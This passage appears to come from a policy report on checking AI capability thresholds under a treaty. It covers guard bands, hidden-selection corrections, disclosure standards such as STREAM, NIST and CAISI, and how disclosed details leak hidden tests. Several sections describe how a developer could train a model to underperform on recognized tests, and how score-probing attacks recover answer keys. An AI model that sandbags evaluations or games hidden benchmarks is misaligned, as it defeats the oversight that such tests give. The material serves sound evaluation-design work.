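| 35 | 4.3 points above | Inconclusive |
| 42 | 2.7 points below | Inconclusive |
| 45 | 5.7 points below | Under |

This protection also means that some models above the threshold will be missed. If the threshold were 35 and GLM-5.2's true score were exactly 39.3, there would still be no verdict against it more than half the time. Using four times as many tasks would halve the guard band. If the parties worry more about missing a dangerous model than about accusing a safe one, they could require a state to show that its model is clearly below the threshold.

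The two meanings of accuracy can also lead to different verdicts. Suppose two-thirds of the variance in GLM-5.2's score came from luck between attempts, as in Miller's example. The standard error for performance on these 285 tasks alone would be 2.4, the guard band would shrink to 3.9 points, and the score would clear 35. The evaluator would have to repeat the tasks to check this assumption.

A guard band covers only the errors that go into its calculation. OIML's guide assumes the people measuring have already corrected for known systematic effects. In an AI test, such effects could include a hint in the prompt or answers that leaked into training data. CTF-Archive is public, so its answers could have leaked, and that would be a separate objection however far the score was above the threshold.

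### How many tests produce a false crossing

Even an accurate test will give a wrong verdict if the evaluator repeats it often enough and reports only the highest score. The table shows the chance of at least one score over the threshold, assuming independent tests with a standard error of 2.9 points.

| Number of tests | True score 3 points below, no guard band | True score 3 points below, with guard band | True score exactly at the threshold, with guard band |
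|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 2% | 23% |
| 10 | 80% | 4% | 40% |
| 20 | 96% | 7% | 64% |

The same thing happens if the evaluator tries 20 prompts, scaffolds or versions of the model and reports the best. The evaluator can correct for this by dividing the 5% error rate by 20, which widens GLM-5.2's guard band from 4.8 points to about 8.1. If 39.3 were the best of 20 results, the score would clear a threshold of 31 but not 32.

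This correction requires knowing how many tests were run. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead ask how many hidden tests a result could survive. For GLM-5.2, assuming independent tests, a finding that the model's score is over 34 would fail if the evaluator had run two tests and reported the better one, while a finding that it is over 30 would survive about 75 tests.

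Tests of similar models on the same tasks are not independent, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. In Yang and Chen's illustrative scenarios, trying 27 related versions has the same effect as 5 to 19 independent tries. An evaluator could fairly use this to argue for a smaller correction, but would need evidence of how closely the results were related.

Many close rankings fail these checks. Yang and Chen examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard and found that 391 were too small to be reliable, even before correction for hidden tries. Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant. If a treaty threshold is "matches or exceeds the leading model", the accused state can reasonably demand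 the same correction.

These objections are strongest against scores close to a threshold. They are much weaker against K3's completed run, because it would still be a genuine success even if the evaluator had tried 20 scaffolds.

### An overall score from one benchmark

Some verdicts may rest on an overall score that combines several benchmarks. CAISI calculates its overall scores with item response theory, a method from human exams that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. It uses the simplest version:

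chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI fit its overall capability scores using 15 benchmarks and 35 models. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. On the scale in CAISI's charts, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise that chance to 91%.

K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, which widens its interval. As a rough illustration, 41 pass-or-fail tasks that a model has an even chance of solving would give a 95% interval of about ±106 points. Adding CTF-Archive's 285 tasks would narrow it to about ±38. The real figures will differ, since ExploitBench gives partial credit and its tasks vary in difficulty.

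The interval may still be too narrow, because this method assumes one number can describe a model's hacking ability. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench but completed an entire network attack, so it may be relatively better at attacking networks than at exploiting browsers. More browser tasks would make the score more precise without revealing that difference.

Adding a large benchmark may not reduce the uncertainty in an overall score much if that score is a simple average, because the smallest benchmark can account for most of the uncertainty. In one family of models, Yang and Chen found that a 1,319-question mathematics test contributed 91% of the variance in a two-test average, while the larger MMLU contributed 9%.

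CAISI also uses item response theory to fill in missing results. It estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's CTF-Archive score of 32 from a subset of the tasks and gave no standard error. A verdict should rest on tasks the model attempted, though such an estimate may be adequate for a chart.

### The facts that settle a sampling objection

A judge resolving a dispute about K3's ten attempts needs a list of every attempt started, along with the rules for stopping and for excluding runs. The list should include crashed and debugging runs, and give each run's start time, model version, settings, tokens used and result. Computing records can help check the list, because 30 hidden attempts could have used up to 3 billion tokens.

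The stopping rule should give the planned number of attempts, or the precision at which testing would end. The exclusion rule should specify which faults invalidate a run, who decides, and whether that person knows the result. Both rules should be dated before the first scored attempt. The International Network considers it best practice to approve the plan before work on the model begins. The evaluator can publish a commitment, which is a digital fingerprint of the plan, to prove the date later.

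If the records show that the evaluator planned ten attempts, started ten and excluded none, the suspicion of cherry-picking is unfounded, and China can dispute only whether one success is enough under the treaty. If the records show 30 more failures, the judge should recalculate the success rate from all 40 attempts.

If the evaluator cannot produce a complete list, it should announce a new set of attempts in advance and report all of them. Testing a claimed success rate of 10% would take about 29 attempts and cost roughly $2,500.

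## What the accused state must be shown

A complete list of attempts can settle a dispute about sampling, but it won't show whether a prompt contained a hint or whether an attacker could match the evaluator's budget. Each objection needs different evidence, and the evaluator holds most of it. The evaluator also has a good reason to limit what it shares, since a state that learns how a test works can train its next model to score low on it. A reasonable compromise is that the state names its objection and says in advance what result would prove it right, and the evaluator then shares the least information needed to check for that result.

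### The disclosure list

The table applies this rule to the main features of a test. The last column shows when the accused state cannot realistically mount a rebuttal without the information. In other cases the information may help but is not essential.

| Item | Least information needed | Result that makes the objection succeed | Essential when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Digital fingerprint of the weights, or exact version name and test date | The evaluator tested a different model | Always |
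| Numerical precision | Number of bits per weight, for every model compared | The gap closes when both models run at the same precision | The threshold is a comparison |
| Serving settings | Temperature, length limits, treatment of earlier reasoning, and provider | The reference model scores higher when served properly | The threshold is a comparison |
| Safeguards | On or off for each model, and how the evaluator removed them | The model succeeds only without them, and the threshold concerns the public product | The threshold concerns the public product or is a comparison |
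| System prompt | Its text, with names from the test masked | It supplies knowledge that the model or attacker should have supplied | Always |
| Tools | A list with permissions, including internet access | A tool did part of the task | Always |
| Scaffold code | Name and version if public, otherwise the code | A rule in it fits only this test, and runs without the rule fail | The evaluator built or changed the scaffold |
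| Budget | Limit, unit, and separate token counts up to the success | A success costs more than the actor could pay | The threshold names an actor or a budget |
| Feedback | What the evaluator told the model, and when | The success depended on a signal no attacker would get | Always |
| Attempts | Every run started, its result, any reason for exclusion, and the stopping rule | The rate across all valid runs is too low | The threshold sets a success rate or a number of tries |
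| Task-level results | A coded label, result and token count for each attempt at each task | The score is too low once invalid successes are removed | The verdict rests on a benchmark score |
| Grading | The method, and how often it passes wrong answers | The corrected score is too low | Always |
| Link to the threshold | A dated explanation of which results count as over | The tasks leave out part of what the threshold describes | Always |
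| Elicitation tried and dropped | The number of set-ups, with their scores | The score is too low after correction for the number of tries | The score is close to the threshold |

An evaluator can identify an open-weight model by publishing a fingerprint of the weights file, which China could compare with Moonshot's release. With a closed model, usually only the developer knows which weights were served under a product name on a given day.

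Precision is the number of bits that store each weight. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and half that at 8 bits. Rounding the weights to save memory, called quantization, usually leaves a score unchanged or lowers it. China would therefore gain nothing by showing that the copy of K3 that finished the range was rounded. It would have a good objection if the threshold were a reference model's performance and the evaluator had rounded only the reference model, because that could have lowered the threshold.

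Serving settings control how the model runs once it is loaded. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with "materially different capabilities", and that software bugs or badly formatted prompts can degrade it without obvious signs. Because these faults also tend to lower scores, China would want the settings mainly for its own rerun, so that nobody could blame a failure on a different set-up.

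Removing a model's safeguards doesn't always raise its score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that one OpenAI model did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. A state that objects to the removal of safeguards should therefore ask for scores with and without them.

Grading matters most when a person or another model marks the answers. Suppose a grader passes 40% of a model's answers, including every correct answer and 10% of the incorrect ones. The true score is then (40% − 10%) ÷ 0.9, or about 33%, which is below a threshold of 35%. McCaslin and colleagues accept a correlation with human experts as validation for an automatic grader, and the correlation in their example is about 0.8. That figure would not be enough for an accused state, because it does not show how often the grader passed wrong answers.

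Task-level results show the state how many successes it would have to discredit. GLM-5.2's score of 39.3% on CTF-Archive equals 112 of 285 tasks. If a treaty set the threshold at 35% with no guard band, China would have to show that 13 of those successes were false to bring the score below it. If the judge removed the disputed tasks from the total instead of counting them as failures, China would have to discredit 19. Token counts would help it decide which ones to challenge. A model that solves a hard task in very few tokens may have memorised the answer, so China could ask for the transcripts of those tasks alone.

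### Requests that mostly reveal the test

A state may also ask for information that reveals more about the test than about the verdict. The judge can filter these requests by asking whether any possible answer would change the outcome.

China does not need a map of The Last Ones to dispute how many attempts the evaluator made. If the verdict is only that K3 can finish the range, China does not need the transcripts of the nine failed runs, which would reveal much of the range's layout and could not change the fact that one run succeeded. If the evaluator used a public scaffold unchanged, China needs only its name and version. Disclosing the answer key and the full text of every task is also hard to justify, since a state can challenge individual successes using coded labels.

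When an evaluator has dropped some elicitation set-ups, the accused state needs to know how many it tried and what each scored. This is enough to correct for a lucky choice of set-up. The state would need to see the prompts and scaffolds themselves only if it had reason to suspect that the evaluator had tuned one on the scored tasks.

The transcript of K3's completed run is the hardest case because it is both the best evidence of whether the model had a hint and nearly a complete guide to the range. China has a strong claim to have the transcript examined, but a weaker claim to read it directly.

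### What STREAM asks for

Existing reporting standards were designed mainly for readers of voluntary safety reports, who cannot demand anything. STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard, covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help people misuse chemistry or biology. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and 23 outside experts commented on drafts. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. The points measure how well a developer describes its tests, so a report on a flawed test can still get a high score.

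Three criteria deal with elicitation. The report must identify the model version and the active safeguards, and describe the prompts, sampling strategy, tools and scaffold. Full credit requires more detail, including the token or time limits and settings such as temperature.

Three more criteria deal with performance. The report must give suitable summary figures, with a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs behind them. It must also give results under other important test conditions, or state that the developer tested none. McCaslin and colleagues think such comparisons discourage developers from reporting only the convenient results. However, none of these criteria explicitly requires the developer to disclose how many runs it discarded.

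In the standard's example of good elicitation reporting, a hypothetical developer generates five answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one. If that score is low, the developer tries up to three more times with different wording. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly on each try would have a 57% chance of at least one correct answer in eight. This procedure is sensible for a company that fears underestimating its own model, and the example describes it openly. But an accused state would need the result of every try to work out the model's per-try success rate.

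STREAM's criteria for thresholds are more useful to the accused state. For full credit, a developer must say which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. It must also say what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion. A treaty evaluator could adopt these criteria almost unchanged.

McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold sensitive details if an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, receives them and makes a statement about them in the report. That works for a company dealing with its own government. In the K3 case, the obvious institutes are AISI and CAISI, but they ran the tests, so China would want someone else to vouch for the withheld details.

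### What developers reported in practice

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard came out. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria in the summary comparison, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question or full elicitation details, or stated what results would have proved its conclusions wrong.

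The scores involve some judgement, and all three researchers also worked on STREAM. They reduced the risk of bias by discussing each score as a group and sending their assessments to the companies for comment. The sample is small and now old, and the researchers thought reporting was improving. But the scores still show that even relatively open developers left out information an accused state would need.

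The way a test is scored can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. If a treaty's threshold were "better than o1", the verdict on o3 could depend on which version was used.

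### Guidance from governments

The US guidance still appears to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public version of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The International Network's guide still linked to that draft in July. In November, NIST asked for comments on another draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about uplift tests, which measure how much AI improves people's performance at a task.

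NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary and makes only mild recommendations about the most useful evidence. According to comments from Princeton University, the draft advises evaluators to document the test settings and to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice and treats the number of attempts per task as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and transcript release to be a precondition for checking safety claims about agents. An accused state would want both changes, since an evaluator could follow the current draft without publishing transcripts or item-level results.

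According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the International Network finished its guide in July 2026, as its members met in Seoul. The guide has the strongest rules on discarded elicitation settings. The Network wants evaluators to list the settings they discarded and record why they made each change and how it affected the results. Evaluators should also keep full logs, the version of the test code, and details of how the model was served. The stated aim is to let others judge whether the final set-up was fair.

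However, the guide does not specify who must receive these records. An evaluator could keep a complete record of 20 discarded scaffolds without showing it to the accused state. The guide also does not cover how to interpret results or the special problems of testing agents, both of which are central to a dispute about The Last Ones.

Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, published a companion statement, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, that does address who should see what. It starts from a presumption of openness. Evaluators should explain the test's purpose and method, identify the model and its settings, report uncertainty, and disclose conflicts of interest. Almost every score should have a confidence interval.

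ISED would withhold dangerous content, attack methods that could help criminals, and test questions that might leak into training data. It distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments may get sensitive material under controls, and developers may need the detailed findings to fix their models.

An accused state does not fit neatly into this scheme. China is a government, but it is outside the network and its accuser may not trust it. Moonshot is a developer, but in a treaty dispute it might use the detailed findings to lower its model's test score without removing the capability. A treaty would need a fourth category for a party that has both a right to challenge the result and a motive to misuse the evidence.

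| Guidance | Elicitation | Sampling | What an evaluator may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Version, safeguards, prompts, tools, scaffold and limits | Number of runs, uncertainty, and results under other conditions | Discarded runs, and sensitive details that a third party has reviewed |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Test settings | Attempts per task and uncertainty | Task-level results and transcripts |
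| International Network guide | Every setting tried or dropped, with reasons | Attempts per task, scoring rule, and the purpose of each run | Delivery of the records to the other side |
| ISED statement | Version, settings and prompts | Confidence intervals, and whether users would make one try or many | Dangerous content, attack methods and test questions |

### CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

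CAISI published evaluations of two Chinese models in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and GLM-5.2 in July. The reports resemble the technical annex a treaty verdict might have, but neither accuses anyone of a breach, so CAISI had no duty to supply everything on the disclosure list.

| Item | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Missing | 8-bit, with a reason |
| Serving settings | Developer's recommended settings | Developer's recommended settings |
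| Safeguards | Missing | Given for every model |
| System prompt | Developer's recommended prompt | The same, plus the text of a mathematics prompt |
| Tools | Missing | Missing |
| Scaffold | Public ReAct scaffold, no version number | The same, with a modified version for ExploitBench |
| Budget | Limits in weighted tokens | Limits in weighted tokens or messages |
| Feedback during runs | Missing | Missing |
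| Attempts started and excluded | Missing | Missing |
| Task-level results | Missing | Missing |
| Uncertainty | Overall score only | Nearly every benchmark score |
| Grading | Brief description, no error rate | Measure for each benchmark, no error rate |
| Elicitation dropped | Missing | Effect of leaving out the mathematics prompt |
| Choice of benchmarks | Fixed in advance | No statement |

The July report is clearly better than the May report. In July, CAISI explains that it ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users, and it checked the set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI also says it switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for the capability tests but left every model's built-in refusals in place. A reader of the May report cannot tell how CAISI handled either precision or safeguards.

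The May report is stronger on benchmark selection. In it, CAISI says it committed to the overall set of benchmarks beforehand and did not choose them according to the results, but it gives no date or document that would let an outsider confirm this. The July report contains no such statement, and CAISI had by then added ExploitBench and dropped ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, without explaining either decision.

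The change could substantially affect the overall score. In May, CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subject areas, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test it listed. If no older test shared that area, ARC-AGI-2 alone carried a fifth of the weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% on it, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63%. Dropping a test on which a model did badly will probably raise the model's overall score, so an accused state would be entitled to know why the test was dropped.

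### Working out the missing attempt counts

Neither report says how many attempts CAISI made at each task, but the standard errors in the July report provide a clue. If every result is a pass or a fail and the results are independent, the number of results is roughly:

n = p × (1 − p) ÷ (standard error)²

Here p is the score as a fraction. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME, a set of 30 mathematics problems, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The formula gives about 216 results. Seven attempts at each problem would give 210, and 207 correct out of 210 is 98.6%. The same method gives a plausible number of attempts for five other benchmarks.

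| Benchmark | Items | GLM-5.2's score | Results that fit | Attempts per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 30 problems | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 210 | 7 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 55 problems | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 220 | 4 |
| SMT 2025 | 58 problems | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 232 | 4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 489 tasks | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 489 | 1 |
| CTF-Archive | 285 tasks | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 285 | 1 |
| ExploitBench | 656 milestones | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 1,968 | 3 |

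These are inferences, and CAISI may have calculated the errors another way. But most of the other models' scores on these benchmarks fit the same counts, which would be an odd coincidence if the method were wrong.

Two scores do not fit the size of their benchmarks. Mythos Preview's 95.0 ± 3.5 on SMT matches 38 correct answers out of 40, but the set has 58 problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 73.6 ± 2.8 on SWE-Bench Verified matches about 250 results, roughly half the 489 tasks. CAISI marks DeepSeek's CTF-Archive score as an estimate from a subset, but does not mark these two that way. There may be an innocent explanation, such as crashed runs or a decision to save money. Since the missing tasks could have been harder or easier than average, a state whose model was compared with either score would need to know what happened.

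The ExploitBench result's standard error of 0.9 points is what CAISI would get by treating every milestone in each of three attempts as a separate result, although milestones for the same vulnerability are related. If GLM-5.2's scores on the 41 vulnerabilities had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for performance on similar vulnerabilities would be about 3.1 points.

CAISI could settle all of this by publishing a table of results with a coded label for each task. Anyone could then count the attempts, find the missing tasks and recalculate the error without seeing the questions.

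### The private benchmark

CAISI built PortBench to test whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, and it has not made the benchmark public. In May it promised to provide a detailed description later, but the July report still contains only a short one. There, CAISI describes the score as the "maximum percentage" of hidden test cases passed, without saying whether this means the best of several attempts, the best submission within one attempt, or something else. If it is the best of several attempts, the score will be higher than the model's average.

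The number of PortBench tasks is also missing. If CAISI calculated the standard error in the usual way, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 43.8, with a standard error of 5.4, is based on at most about 85 results, because percentages cannot vary enough to produce so large an error in a bigger sample.

PortBench matters because the three largest gaps in the May report were in results that outsiders cannot fully check. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions were not public, 16 behind on PortBench, and 14 behind on CTF-Archive, where its score was an estimate. On the other six benchmarks, the two models were within 5 points of each other, and DeepSeek led on four.

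CAISI describes PortBench and its ARC-AGI-2 questions as uncontaminated, so leaked answers may have inflated DeepSeek's scores on public tests. Alternatively, DeepSeek may be worse at the skills the private tests measure, or PortBench may be faulty. An accused state would have trouble deciding between these explanations without more information about the private tasks.

*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026) makes this complaint about closed testing in general, arguing that private methods, code and data make it harder for others to scrutinise an evaluation or build on it. The article appeared on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data that has an obvious interest in openness, but the complaint still applies to PortBench. It applies more strongly to the White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *White House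 finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the government finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not disclosed the document or the testing metrics.

Publishing all of PortBench would answer the critics but spoil the test for future models. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question, redacted if necessary, which risks much less contamination than publishing the whole set. STREAM also calls for stating whether the example is representative in difficulty. For PortBench, CAISI could add the number of tasks, the programming languages, and a definition of "maximum".

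DeepSeek, Z.ai and the Chinese government do not appear to have published a detailed challenge to CAISI's methods. Both companies claimed more for their models than CAISI found. DeepSeek reported results that were about level with US models released two months before V4 Pro, while CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, well above CAISI's finding on PortBench. If China argued in a treaty dispute that an evaluator had overstated either model's capability, the evaluator could cite the developer's own scores.

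## What each disclosure gives away about the tests

A developer that knows a test's contents can change its model's score without changing what the model can do elsewhere. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrated this with small language models trained on the questions of public benchmarks. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, one of them, a version of T5, scored 99.5%, while the best score on the official leaderboard was GPT-4o's 80.4%.

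An accused state would want its model to score low. If China had the layout of The Last Ones, Moonshot could train its next model to give up whenever it met that network's machine names, while keeping its hacking ability everywhere else. Scher and Thiergart warn that proving a model is not underperforming on purpose may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. Keeping the tasks secret is an easier defence, because a developer that doesn't know them has to weaken its model across a wide range of hacking work to be sure of a low score, and that weakening is roughly what the treaty is meant to achieve. Disclosure can't alter the K3 weights that are already public, so secrecy mainly protects tests of later models.

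NIST (2026) takes the same precaution in AITE, a testing programme it launched in July, which runs models on data their developers have never seen. NIST still publishes the name of each dataset, the task, the metric, the scores and their uncertainty.

### Public scores and private scores

The usual evidence that secrecy matters is that models do worse on private tests. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 16 points on the private PortBench but by 5 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified. The table adds five other models from CAISI's two reports.

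| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek's score dropped 30 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model with almost the same public score, dropped 32. The order of the models is also nearly the same on both tests, which suggests that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weak ones more sharply. Contamination, meaning that a model saw the public test's tasks or answers in training, could also explain DeepSeek's drop.

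The two tests also measure different skills. One measures code repair, while PortBench measures translation between programming languages and gives partial credit. CAISI used the same public scaffold for both and allowed twice as many tokens on PortBench. But rewriting a program may need far more than twice the tokens, and a plain scaffold may suit some models badly on long tasks.

Chance could also explain the 11-point difference between DeepSeek's two deficits. If Opus 4.6's error margins were about the same as Opus 4.8's, that difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in seven. The PortBench result is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek's training data contained the public test.

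There is much better evidence that SWE-Bench Verified has leaked in general. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI did not question any Chinese models, so this does not show that DeepSeek memorised anything, though DeepSeek could easily have trained on the same public code.

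OpenAI's other reason was that the grading was faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some hidden tests required a particular function name, and others checked for extra features, that the task description never mentioned.

The faulty grading made the leak worse. A solution to one task could pass only if it added a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the software's release notes while working on the task, and a better programmer without that memory would probably have failed.

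Comparing public and private tasks of the same kind avoids some of these complications. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI puzzles, found that scores dropped by 10–20% from public to private sets, although only 13 of the 66 papers it covered reported both. The comparison is still imperfect because, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the public evaluation puzzles in the first version of the benchmark were generally easier than the private ones. An evaluator that wants to measure contamination should write one pool of tasks, divide it in half at random, and publish only one half.

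### What a state could learn from each item

A harmless test makes it easiest to see how much an item reveals. Suppose a model has to use an imaginary town library's computer system to find the book that has been overdue longest and email the borrower a reminder. Years ago the library changed its software and left the oldest loans in an archive file. A model that searches only the main database will pick the wrong book.

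The table runs from the least revealing item to the most revealing.

| Item | What the state would read | What it would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 2 million tokens per attempt | The task may take many steps |
| Attempt count | 4 successes in 10 attempts | The task is possible but not easy for this model |
| Generic scaffold | Public code for a standard loop | How the model calls its tools |
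| Task-level scores | Task 9 failed | Little at first, more with each model tested |
| Grader rules | The email must give the right title and due date | The goal, and the smallest mistake that counts as failure |
| Tuned prompt | "Check for records kept outside the main database" | The trick |
| Transcript | Every command, file and reply | The whole library and a route through it |

Thousands of different tasks could have the same budget and attempt count. A state that knew the budget could train its model to waste tokens until the budget ran out, but the model would then be slow at everything, and customers would notice. CAISI publishes PortBench's budget and scaffold but keeps the tasks secret, so it evidently considers this risk small.

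A generic scaffold reveals nothing about the library, but a model trained to fail tests can recognize one from the scaffold's standard wording. Hiding the scaffold's name would not help much, since a developer could train against all the popular scaffolds. Rewording the standard prompts for each test would help more.

Task-level scores become informative when a state can compare them across several models. Say the library task is task 9 in a set of 20 office tasks. The state submits a version of its model that writes poor emails, and tasks 9 and 14 fail. It then submits one that struggles with old file formats, and task 9 fails again. The state now knows that task 9 involves both emails and old files. One model's scores would not have shown this. The evaluator can make comparison harder by giving the tasks new code labels in each dispute.

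A state that knows the grader's rules could train its model to fail in a precise way, such as by leaving due dates out of reminders. The model would still find the book and write to the borrower, but the grader would fail it. In OpenAI's "edit_only" case, knowing what the grader required had the opposite effect, turning a likely failure into a pass.

A tuned prompt reveals more than its length suggests, because engineers usually write it after watching models get stuck. A transcript reveals even more, because the state could use it to rebuild the library on its own computers and rehearse as often as it liked. Once a state has read any transcript of a task, even of a failed attempt, the evaluator should treat that task as public.

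### Learning a hidden test from its scores

A state that sees no tasks can still learn about a test by submitting model after model and reading the scores. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the state answers yes to all of them and gets 54. If it then changes only its first answer to no and gets 53, the correct answer to that question is yes. By repeating this for the other questions, it can get the whole answer key in 100 submissions, because it can work out the last answer from the total.

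Rounding the scores would stop this simple method but not a cleverer one that Blum and Hardt (2015) described for machine learning competitions in *The Ladder*. The competitor submits many sheets of random answers, keeps those that score at least half, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each kept sheet is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The table gives approximate scores for the final sheet, which would still score 50% on new questions.

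| Sheets submitted | Score on a 100-question test | Score on a 1,000-question test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 52% |
| 25 | 61% | 54% |
| 100 | 70% | 57% |
| 400 | 86% | 64% |

The false gain grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of submissions to questions, so a test ten times as long can allow about ten times as many submissions for the same false gain. An accused state would reverse the method by giving the opposite of each majority answer. It would score about 30% after 100 submissions without having become any worse at the subject.

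This can also happen to honest researchers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst looking for patterns in random data, where no method can be right more than 50% of the time. The analyst used a held-out set of 10,000 examples to decide which of 10,000 variables to keep, then used the same set to check the result. When the analyst kept 500 variables, the reported accuracy was over 63%.

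More detailed scores leak information about the tests faster. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission sent each question to one of two real models, chosen at random, and the final submission followed a majority vote like Blum and Hardt's. In one version, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a separate score for each category of task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well in every category.

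The attack often produced a false winner, a final submission that ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. This happened in 49% of trials on average when overall scores were disclosed and in 95% when category scores were. On the HELM Lite benchmark, the figures were 0.8% and 99%. The benchmarks had only about five to ten categories each, so a table of results for every task could presumably leak even more.

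These attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than any treaty would allow. Ordinary use seems to do much less damage. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting, and Blum and Hardt saw little in a photo-rating contest with 1,785 scored submissions. But those competitors were mostly trying to build better models. A state facing penalties might run the attack deliberately, and even a few submissions can matter near a threshold. On 285 yes-or-no questions, the size of CTF-Archive, ten submissions would add about 4 points, close to GLM-5.2's guard band of 4.8 on that benchmark.

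The ARC-AGI organisers faced this problem with a hidden test. They used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that competitors had received about 10,000 scores on them. The organisers' remedy was to use one hidden set for scores during a competition and another for the final ranking. A treaty evaluator could do the same, but the final set would also leak if it were used for every challenge.

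### How many challenges to allow, and how finely to report

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the competitor sees the old best again. With a margin of 5 points, and scores rounded to the nearest 5, a series of submissions would look like this:

| Submission | True score on the test | Published score |
|---|---|---|
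| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 53 | 50 |
| 3 | 47 | 50 |
| 4 | 56 | 55 |
| 5 | 58 | 55 |
| 6 | 62 | 60 |

The competitor can't tell that the second sheet was better than the third, so it can't use the small differences that the voting attack needs. An accused state would be trying to get its score below a threshold, so the evaluator would reverse the rule and publish a new score only after a clear fall.

The Ladder protects category scores less well than overall scores. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on one benchmark, false winners fell to 8% of trials with overall scores but only to 67% with category scores. A larger margin helps, but it can also hide a real change, which would be unfair to a state that has reduced its model's hacking ability and wants the evaluator to confirm it.

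A treaty can reveal even less by answering only "over" or "under". Dwork and colleagues calculate the risk by counting the different sequences of answers the state could have received before its next submission. Suppose a model over the threshold has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck. Three over-or-under answers can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences, so the chance that the state's next model passes by luck is at most 8 in 1,000. One score reported to the nearest percentage point has 101 possible values, which raises the limit to about 10%. After two such scores, the limit is above 100%, so the calculation no longer limits the risk.

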